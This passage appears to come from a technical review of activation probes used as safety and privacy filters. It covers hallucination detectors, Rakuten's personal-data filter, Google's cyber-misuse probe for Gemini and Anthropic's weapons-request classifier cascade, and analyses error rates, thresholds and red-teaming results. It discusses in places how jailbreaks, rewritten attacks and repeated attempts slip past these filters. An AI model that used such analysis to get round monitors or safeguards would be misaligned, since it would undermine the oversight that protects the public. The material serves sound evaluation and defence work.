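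On a second set, RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it unsolved for activation-based detection, which goes too far. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.763 on RAGTruth for a probe on a model that only reads the answers. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × share right × detection rate / (share right + detection rate)

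Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, which may have been too few. The F1 of the probe in *Grounding Probes* fell to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10 percent of answers. A detector would get that score if, for example, it found 60 percent of the errors and only 30 percent of its alarms were correct.

*HalluScan* (2026) shows how much the base rate can contribute to an apparent failure to transfer. It tested six detection methods on data where the hallucination rate was 93 percent for scientific questions and 2.5 percent for commonsense ones. Thresholds taken from domains with many hallucinations gave an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense questions, barely better than the roughly 0.05 from flagging every answer.

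Few papers report results at a stated false positive rate. One that does is *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which trained on labels published by Obeso and colleagues. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, a small neural network detected 70 percent of hallucinations on LongFact and a linear probe detected 69 percent, but on another test set the network detected 69 percent and the linear probe only 17 percent. The paper's figures need some caution because it gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy, which should differ. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) looks for mistakes in a model's calls to external software. For comparison, *HalluPeer* (2026) tests language models that search the text of scientific peer reviews for hallucinations, without using activations.

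| Source and detector | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, LoRA probe, 70B model | 10% | 72% |
| *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, small network on LongFact | 10% | 70% |
| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes on 70B models | about 34% | 90% |
| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes on models of about 8B | 50–60% | 90% |
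| *HalluPeer*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reading text | 22.1% | 100% |
| *HalluPeer*, Claude Opus 4.7 reading text | 0.3% | 85% |

The tasks differ, so the table isn't a ranking, but all of these probes have much higher false positive rates than Claude Opus 4.7. That model found 17 of 20 real hallucinations, a sample so small that its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. Even 62 percent would be good with so few false alarms. These results support using probes as a low-compute first stage to select what a stronger model should check.

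### Removing personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten's filter checks customers' messages before they go to outside companies that run AI models, and removes any name, address, phone number or email address it flags. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how Goodfire and Rakuten built it. Goodfire is reporting on its own product, and Rakuten employees co-wrote the paper.

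Rakuten can't read the activations of another company's model, so it runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside as a "sidecar" and applies the probe to that. A probe adds almost no computation to a model that is already running, but here Rakuten has to run an extra pass through the sidecar. The sidecar doesn't have to generate any text.

Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages written by a language model to avoid using customers' private data. It tested them on real Rakuten messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal details. This is a much better test than holding back some of the synthetic messages.

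The study compares probes that read the raw activation after layer 12, with 4,096 numbers per token, to probes that read 32,768 sparse autoencoder features computed from the same activation. The classifiers combine many decision trees instead of using a single linear rule. The two approaches were closer on synthetic messages, but on real ones the probe on raw activations lost much more of its detection rate. Goodfire suggests several explanations, including the large shift from synthetic to real text and the amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English-only synthetic data, the sparse autoencoder features had no advantage.

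Goodfire says the result surprised it, because most earlier work had found no benefit from such features. The result shows that the features are worth trying when the training data differ from real traffic, but one success on one company's data is not enough to overturn the earlier work.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the task. This simpler method matched the feature probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and did better when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire's customer page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, nevertheless advertises "best-in-class recall" (detection rate). Goodfire's better argument for probes is that once the sidecar is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data with little training and almost no extra computation.

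The probe does better against language models used as judges. When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, the model scored an F1 of 51 percent, compared with 96 percent for the probe on the same model. Among judges that performed about as well as the probe, GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. The customer page gives a range of 15 to 500 times. Both ranges compare the probe with general-purpose models, and the smaller DeBERTa would presumably be cheap to run too.

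For this filter, missing personal data does more harm than a false alarm. If the filter misses a phone number, the number goes to an outside company, and neither Rakuten nor the customer sees anything unusual. If it removes a brand name because it mistook it for a person's name, the agent may misunderstand the request, but the customer will probably notice and rephrase. An operator who relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about false alarms and might raise the threshold when it should be lower.

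Goodfire reports detection rates and F1 but no false positive rate, so readers can't calculate how many harmless words the filter removes. An F1 of 96 percent doesn't determine the detection rate either. That rate could be 100 percent with some false alarms, or 92 percent with none, in which case the filter would miss 8 of every 100 personal details. The looser scoring method also overlooks partial leaks, because it counts an address as found even if half of its tokens remain.

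### When the labels are wrong

All these error rates compare a detector with labels that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a test are wrong, and a probe disagrees with the labels in 2 percent of cases. The probe must then have reproduced at least three fifths of the labelling mistakes, so its true error rate is between 3 and 7 percent. Another probe that disagrees with the labels in 5 percent of cases could be perfect. A probe whose measured error is below the error rate of the labels can therefore be worse than one with a higher measured error.

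The error rate in the labels for invented entities is far above a few percent. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84 percent, but with such a small sample the true agreement could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 percent. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the genuine details it examined.

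The system correctly labelled every planted error it examined, but it failed to pick out some of them. The main tests score only the details it picks out, so they leave out errors it overlooks. If the system overlooks the same share of errors in ordinary answers, the LoRA probe's 72 percent detection rate on LongFact could mean that it catches anywhere from 58 to 78 percent of all invented details.

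Genuine details wrongly labelled as hallucinations can make a good probe look bad. If 200 of 1,000 details are invented and correctly labelled, 126 of the 800 genuine ones would also carry the label "hallucination". A perfect probe would flag only 200 of the 326 details with that label, for a measured detection rate of 61 percent. With 400 invented details, the rate would be 81 percent. The probe's 72 percent may therefore understate its quality, or the probe may have learned to copy the labelling system's tendency to mark obscure but real names as invented. More labels from the same system would not show which explanation is correct.

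Using Claude Opus 4 to label a test set of 224 answers changed AUROC by only about 0.01. This suggests that random errors by one labelling model don't explain the results. But both labelling models come from Anthropic, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

Some disagreements come from the labelling rule. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) also checks claims by web search, but counts partially true, vague and unverifiable ones as true. A mention of a real person with no trace on the web would count as a hallucination under Obeso and colleagues' rule but as true under this one, so error rates measured under the two rules aren't comparable. The stricter rule suits highlighting that warns readers about details nobody could confirm, and the looser one suits counting definite falsehoods.

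Goodfire tested label noise by giving up to half of the personal details in its training data the wrong type, for example marking a phone number as an email address. Probes on sparse autoencoder features generally handled the noise better than probes on raw activations. But a filter that removes every type of personal data would still remove a phone number it mistook for an email address. The experiment didn't test the more dangerous mistake of labeling a phone number as harmless.

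Wrong labels matter most when the false positive rate must be very low. To show a rate of 0.1 percent on 10,000 details labelled genuine, a probe can raise at most 10 alarms. If 0.5 percent of those details are actually invented, a perfect probe will raise 50 and fail the test. Checking the 50 alarms by hand would reveal the wrong labels with far less work than relabelling all 10,000 details, though it wouldn't reveal invented details that both the labels and the probe had missed.

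## Google's filter for cyber misuse of Gemini

A filter against misuse may refuse a legitimate request, so it can tolerate fewer false alarms than software that highlights doubtful details. Kramár and colleagues developed probes at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for their case study. The probe reads the activations that the model computes from the user's input, not those from its answer. Each alarm applies to the whole prompt, including any earlier turns.

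Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because legitimate requests look similar. A security engineer may ask how a past break-in worked or ask a model to search code for weaknesses, and an attacker may ask nearly the same thing. Harmful requests also somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common. Gemini's developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues don't consider such training robust enough on its own. Checking every prompt with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service.

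### Nine kinds of test prompt

The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples and tested them on nine sets of prompts. No prompt appears in both the training and the test data, and most of the test sets also differ from the training data in kind:

| Test set | Correct label | Difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | harmless | coding requests from a different Google product |
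| Ordinary long prompts | harmless | no long prompts in training |
| Short security questions | harmless | similar kind, new prompts |
| Security conversations | harmless | training conversations strung together from single questions |
| Short attack requests | harmful | similar kind, new prompts |
| Long prompts with an attack request | harmful | no long prompts in training |
| Conversations that turn harmful | harmful | only 41 examples in training |
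| Known jailbreaks | harmful | none in training |
| Rewritten attack requests | harmful | none in training |

A jailbreak changes a request to get around a model's safeguards. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests to make them harder to recognise.

The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts. To make them, the researchers had Gemini reproduce public code repositories and put a coding question before or after them. They hid attack requests in long prompts in much the same way. They kept long prompts out of the training data because the activations don't all fit in their hardware's memory and training on them cost 22 times as much.

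These differences make the test more informative than one on held-out training examples, because a probe that had only learned the style of one product's traffic would do badly. However, the long prompts and the conversations are synthetic, and real users may write different ones.

### Why averaging loses a short passage

The mean probe is the linear probe from the first section with the plainest way of combining tokens:

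score = average of w·x over all tokens

The other main designs first pass each activation through a small network, which turns it into a shorter vector y. An attention probe then computes a weighted average:

score = Σ exp(q·y) × (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

The learned vector v scores each token, and the learned vector q determines that token's weight. Kramár and colleagues use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their scores. EleutherAI's blog post *attention probes* proposed attention probes with several heads as an alternative to the plain average.

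Suppose an attack request has 50 tokens that each score 4, while all other tokens in the prompt score −1. The attention probe gives each token of the request 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. With an alarm at zero or above, both probes catch the request in a short prompt and miss it in a long one:

| Length of the prompt | Mean | Attention | Highest average of ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
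| 200 tokens | 0.25 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens | −0.9997 | −0.96 | 4 |

Each token of the request would have to score about 18,000 for the mean to reach zero in the long prompt. The attention probe would have to give each of those tokens about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary token. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such extreme weights, because a factor of 148 is more than enough there.

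MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, avoids the average altogether:

score = sum over all heads of the highest v·y of any token

Adding harmless text to a prompt can't lower its maximum token score, but it gives the probe more chances to be wrong. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, about 0.1 percent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm, compared with 59 percent of those with 900,000 tokens.

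The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. For every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens, it computes the attention probe's weighted average, and the highest of these averages becomes the score:

window score = Σ exp(q·y) × (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y), over ten neighbouring tokens

score = highest window score in the prompt

The rest of the prompt can't dilute a window of ten tokens, and a single odd token usually has to outweigh nine neighbours to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, with ten heads, as their "selected probe" for further experiments. On long prompts, the designs performed as follows:

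| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two designs raise almost no alarms on long prompts, so they also raise almost no false ones. The results show that attention probes trigger too rarely on long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the probes trigger too often.

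Nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe probably missed seven of 231 prompts. Its true miss rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. The main finding still holds, because the attention probe would have missed 203 of the same prompts.

The last row of the table shows that attention probes can handle long prompts if their training data includes some. The selected probe does nearly as well without long prompts in training, so its training doesn't require 22 times the resources. On public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did at least as well as the newer designs.

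Research on other tasks gives some support to the explanation that averaging dilutes the signal. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, taking the maximum beat taking the mean on one model by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when they were limited to 1,024. But the maximum is not always best. On texts of at most 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for reading only the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. McKenzie and colleagues had found that reading only the last token was consistently the worst method on their conversations. A developer therefore has to test the methods on prompts of the length and kind that the filter will process.

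### The threshold as a statement of tolerated error

Each probe needs a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate validation set:

weighted error = Σ weight × error rate / Σ weights

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarm on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missed attack | 5 |
| False alarm on security work that resembles an attack | 2 |

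Kramár and colleagues want to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but they accept occasionally flagging a security question. They also write that "true negatives are very rare", evidently meaning that real attacks are rare.

According to its overview of the data, the paper uses only ordinary short prompts and short attack requests to choose the threshold, though an appendix also lists validation examples for some other sets. If the overview is right, the weight of 2 affects only the finished probe's score, and the choice of threshold depends on the weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile only if each additional percentage point of false alarms comes with more than 10 additional percentage points of attacks caught.

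We can use Provost and Fawcett's formula from the second section to work out how bad this ratio makes one error relative to the other. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one, and a ratio of 10 implies that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless request. Kramár and colleagues give no such estimate. The factor depends on the base rate, so if one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same ratio would imply a factor of about 100.

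In an earlier version of the study, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With one attack in 10,000 requests, a miss would then be only about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers changed the weight once, because the earlier one seemed to produce few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They had also tried fixed limits on the false positive rate and found them confusing, because small changes in a probe could make the result jump. The final weights therefore reflect which error rates looked acceptable to the researchers after they had seen some results, and they deserve credit for publishing both versions. For the selected design, the results are:

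| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **Share of attacks missed** | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long prompts with an attack request | 3.03% | 9.96% |
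| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Rewritten attack requests | 42.46% | 69.61% |
| **Published test error** | **2.64%** | **0.88%** |

The test errors in the bottom row are weighted averages with different weights, so the lower one doesn't mean that the filter is better.

If a million short requests included 100 attacks, the probe at its final threshold would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 78 would be correct. With the earlier weights, it would catch about 83 and raise about 2,100 false alarms. The change catches eight more attacks but adds 4,900 false alarms, or about 600 for each additional attack caught. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if another classifier checks each flagged prompt, but they are hardly acceptable if the software refuses flagged requests.

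False alarms also affect some users more than others. At a rate of 6.71 percent, a security engineer who asks 15 short questions a day would trigger about one a day. The rate for longer conversations is higher but uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. Giving these errors a low weight makes sense if security questions are a small part of all traffic, but it is harder to justify if alarms lead to refusals, because some of the people refused would be defending against attacks.

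### Comparing the probe with language models

The selected probe has a slightly higher published test error than two of the three language models that read the prompt as text. The test error is 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71 percent for the smaller Flash-Lite. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the probe, which applies the MultiMax rule after training, outperforms all the language models, but its test error of 2.50 percent is lower only than Flash-Lite's.

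The order changes under the earlier weights, where the selected probe's error is 0.88 percent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. This is partly because a probe's threshold can be adjusted when the weights change, while the language models only answer yes or no. The plain attention probe matches Pro at 0.94 percent, although it misses 92.21 percent of long attacks at that threshold. Because a single weighted score can hide such a failure on long attacks, anyone deciding whether to use a filter needs to see the separate error rates.

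The rates also differ in ways that no choice of weights captures, and no design was best on all nine sets. Flash misses 20.65 percent of rewritten attacks, about half the probe's rate, but flags 14.09 percent of harmless short security questions, about twice the probe's rate.

### Picking the best of 100 training runs

Training starts from random weights, so two probes of the same design can have different error rates. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. This cut the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs, though the median cut was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered much more, as the gap between the mean probe and the best design was over 13 times that median.

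Selecting a probe on validation data is legitimate because the test prompts are separate. But the published figures describe the probe that scored best on validation data out of 100, and a developer who trains only one would probably get somewhat worse results. For many designs, another of the 100 probes would have done much better on the test data than the chosen one. Validation scores therefore predicted test results imperfectly, and may predict results on live traffic just as imperfectly.

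To check whether the selected design's lead was luck, the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 100 probes from their results and picked the best from each. The selected design beat the mean probe every time and the plain attention probe in more than 99.6 percent of draws. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve only 51 percent of the time. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the one it found also takes maxima over tokens. The results are strong evidence that designs that take maxima beat those that average on these tests, but they provide almost no evidence about which of the designs that take maxima is best.

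The error bars on the overall results are wide, and most of them overlap. The probes' error bars show only how much the test error would vary if someone trained another 100 probes and picked the best. They leave out the uncertainty from small test sets, so the true uncertainty about the probes is larger. The language models' error bars include only the uncertainty from small test sets.

### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

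Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it if the score reaches the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts with scores in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe can't cause a refusal without the second classifier.

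To find good thresholds, the researchers start with Flash classifying every prompt. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing the end where saving another call to Flash adds the least error. This can even reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The best result came from using Flash on about 8 percent of prompts, which gave a lower test error than either classifier alone. Using Flash more often made the result worse. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the larger and more expensive Pro.

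The researchers put the cost of the cascade at roughly one fiftieth that of using Flash for every prompt. The exact saving is unclear. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much if all prompts were equally long, but an appendix puts the share sent to Flash at about 3 percent. The saving would be large even if the cascade cost a twelfth as much.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is weaker, because the error bars overlap. The researchers also compared a range of thresholds on the test data, which can make the best result look better than it is. They argue that this effect is small because they varied only one setting. The safer conclusion is that a probe that occasionally defers to a language model can roughly match that model's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

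The cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. An attack that scores very low never reaches Flash, and a harmless prompt that scores very high raises an alarm without Flash checking it. Flash can therefore correct most of the probe's errors only if most of them fall near the threshold, which may not be the case for kinds of prompts missing from the validation data.

### Users who try again

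Kramár and colleagues say that every method missed at least 1 percent of known jailbreaks, although their results include a MultiMax variant that missed 0.8 percent but flagged 43.97 percent of harmless long prompts. They suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason the selected probe missed 42.46 percent of the rewritten attacks. The researchers also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the filter.

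A small miss rate gives less protection against someone who can choose what to send. If the probe misses 2.41 percent of jailbreaks and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 30 different attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through. But those attempts would also raise about 29 alarms. An operator who counts alarms per user could notice the pattern long before the thirtieth attempt, even if no single alarm is reliable enough to justify blocking an account. This is only a rough estimate of the risk, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

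### What Google has published about live use

The study's error rates all come from prepared test sets. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of misuse probes in publicly available versions of Gemini, and they thank the Google team that added the probes. This is good evidence that Google runs such probes. But they don't report how many prompts the deployed probes flag, how many of the alarms are right or how many attacks get through, so outsiders can't check the claim of success.

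Kramár and colleagues also don't say which design Google deployed or what threshold it uses. *Speculative Probing* (2026), a later paper on monitoring language models, describes MultiMax as Google's "production-style" probe, but the plain version flagged 7.76 percent of harmless long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not select it. They don't say what the software does after an alarm either, so readers can't judge whether a false positive rate of 0.7 percent on ordinary short prompts would be low enough.

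Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which it made available worldwide in October 2026. A probe trained on one model's activations may need a new threshold or retraining for the next. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks: an analysis of the request and its context, "internal components" that detect harmful inputs that look innocent, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning. The internal components could be probes or other classifiers, and the article gives no error rates. Google could estimate what share of alarms are correct by having people review a random sample. Estimating how many attacks get through would be harder, because reviewers would also have to search the far larger number of prompts that raised no alarm.

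## Anthropic's filter for weapons-related requests, and the filters that followed

Unlike Google, Anthropic has published how often one of its misuse filters flags live traffic. The filter blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is one of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help with making the most strictly controlled toxic chemicals.

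The first-generation filter, from 2025, checked the user's input and the model's output with two separate classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but increased computation by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe puts a linear probe before a classifier that judges the request and the answer together.

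### A probe that can escalate but not refuse

The new filter is the cascade described in the first section. Its probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the escalated exchanges as text. For those exchanges, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

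Suppose the system refuses when the final score is zero or higher. If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier score is −2 instead, the final score is 0.2 and the system refuses. The probe's score has slightly more than half the weight in the final score, whereas in Google's cascade the language model alone decides the uncertain cases.

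Combining the two scores helps because the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with activations from the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. On the same exchanges, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4 percent of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

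On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. If every alarm from the probe led to a refusal, the system would refuse one exchange in 18, which no operator could accept. Escalating those exchanges only uses some computation. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1 percent of the computation needed to run the model.

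### Why one spike must not stop an answer

A single odd token can still cause a harmless request to be refused, because an extreme probe score can outweigh the second classifier's score. If the probe gave one harmless token a score of 10 and the classifier's score was −4, the final score would be 3.7 and the system would refuse.

The moving average over 16 tokens, explained in the first section, prevents this, but it protects much less against a passage full of odd tokens. If five of the 16 tokens score 10 and the other eleven score −3, the average is still about 1.1. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, windows shorter or longer than about 16 tokens let more attacks through.

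The training has to solve another problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is complete. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless explanation, and only one of them may go on to something dangerous. If training gave every token equal weight, it would treat the same opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a probability of 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by its own smoothed score:

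weight = exp(smoothed score) / Σ exp(smoothed score)

loss = Σ weight × error

The error at a position is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Take an exchange with 100 positions, of which 90 have a smoothed score of −4 and ten have a score of 2:

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 3.63 | 0.21 |
| harmless | 0.23 | 2.08 |

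The new weights put 98 percent of the total on the ten high-scoring positions. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has correctly flagged the dangerous part, and training hardly penalises the low scores on the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores are a false alarm that would have interrupted a user, and the loss is about nine times as large as with equal weights. The probe missed the fewest attacks when the researchers used both the smoothing and the weighted loss, and the most when they used neither.

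### What a flag rate says about false alarms

The 0.05 percent figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which an operator runs a filter on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Because the filter blocked no one, the test can't show how people react to refusals, for instance by rephrasing a harmless question or trying another attack.

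Anthropic's summary calls the result a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refuses. This is a flag rate, because nobody had labelled the traffic. How many of the flags were mistakes depends on how many users were asking for something dangerous. With an assumed detection rate of 90 percent, a flag rate of 0.05 percent is consistent with all of these cases:

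| Harmful share of traffic | False positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.050% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

As long as harmful requests are rare, the flag rate shows that the false positive rate across all traffic can't be noticeably higher than 0.05 percent. The lack of labels hardly matters here, and the evidence that the filter disturbs few users is good. But the flag rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the system catches, since a filter that never flagged anything would have an even lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues also report no review of the flagged exchanges, which would show how many were harmless.

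The ceiling also applies only to the average user. If questions about chemistry and biology made up 1 percent of traffic and all the flags fell on them, the system would refuse one in 20 of those questions.

The comparison with the first generation needs some care too. Anthropic's summary describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as a drop of 87 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the first-generation design, and it refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic:

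| System | Relative computation | Live traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

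The new system refuses requests about a third less often than that version, but more often than the two systems Anthropic built in between. The rates come from different periods, so small differences between them may mean little. They don't show that the probe reduced refusals, but the filter clearly takes much less compute to run because of the probe.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks can show

Anthropic tested the system by red-teaming, which means asking people to break a system so that its developers can find the weaknesses first. Participants received eight weapons-related questions and could earn up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked across them. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. A universal jailbreak has to do this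 for all eight.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four systems, but it is based on a single discovery. If the new system were only as robust as the cascade of two text classifiers, participants would still have had about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts. Even at the rate of the first-generation design, the chance would have been about 12 percent.

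These figures assume independent attempts, but the same people try many variations of one idea, so the true uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between campaigns. The results are encouraging evidence that the new system is at least about as robust as the ones that use more compute, and weak evidence that it is more robust.

A failure to find a universal jailbreak mainly shows how much effort people spent looking for one. Participants in the reward programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers. Experts outside the programme later found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result was accurate, but it did not predict what more skilled attackers could do.

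If people like the participants found a universal jailbreak once every 580 hours on average, they would have roughly a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The result therefore doesn't rule out a rate just below one per 580 hours, and ten people working full time put in that many hours in about a week and a half. The risk to the public also depends on how many people are trying, how skilled they are, and whether those who succeed share their method, none of which red-teaming measures. An attack that gets the model to answer seven of the eight questions may also be dangerous, even though it doesn't count as universal.

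Anthropic seems to accept this limit. When it launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. The company aims to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough to find that it can respond before anyone uses them at scale. A reward programme of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

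Some tests are much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the company Trajectory Labs tested its cyber filter for roughly 74 hours, with over 6,500 requests. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the same calculation as before, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak could only make it unlikely that such testing would find more than one every 25 hours on average.

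### When technical words raise the alarm

Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the Haiku classifier to each refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They report that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier at those thresholds, but not how many more. The second stage can correct some of these mistakes, but the probe's score makes up 55 percent of the final score.

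*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A biologist and someone planning an attack may use the same terms for a dangerous organism. Probes of this kind learn mainly from the few positions with the highest scores, so technical words can dominate the result even when the rest of the conversation is clearly harmless. The weighted loss that solves the problem of harmless openings may therefore contribute to false alarms on expert questions. Three of the study's authors work at Anthropic, and two of them also worked on the original probe.

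The researchers note that the earlier training data contained many harmless scientific conversations and conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem. Their conclusion is plausible, but they would need to vary the amount and kind of data to show it.

In training, their own method still computes averages over 16 tokens, but it scores the whole exchange by the mean of the eight highest. It also adds a penalty when the suspicious parts of a harmless exchange have very uneven scores. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too tended to make detection worse, because these can contain several separate suspicious passages.

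On biology data with Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose only from 97.4 to 98.2 percent, but He and colleagues report a relative improvement of 35.55 percent in the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. With that improvement, a probe that had caught 50 of 100 harmful exchanges would catch about 68. The evidence from chemistry is more mixed, because the gain was clearly larger than the variation between training runs with Qwen3 8B but about the same size as that variation with Llama.

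The measured gains are more convincing than the explanation for them. He and colleagues describe the eight averages as separate pieces of evidence that have to agree. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight of them can fit into 23 tokens. A single extreme token raises the averages of 16 windows, enough to fill all eight places, so requiring eight high windows can't by itself stop one word from causing an alarm.

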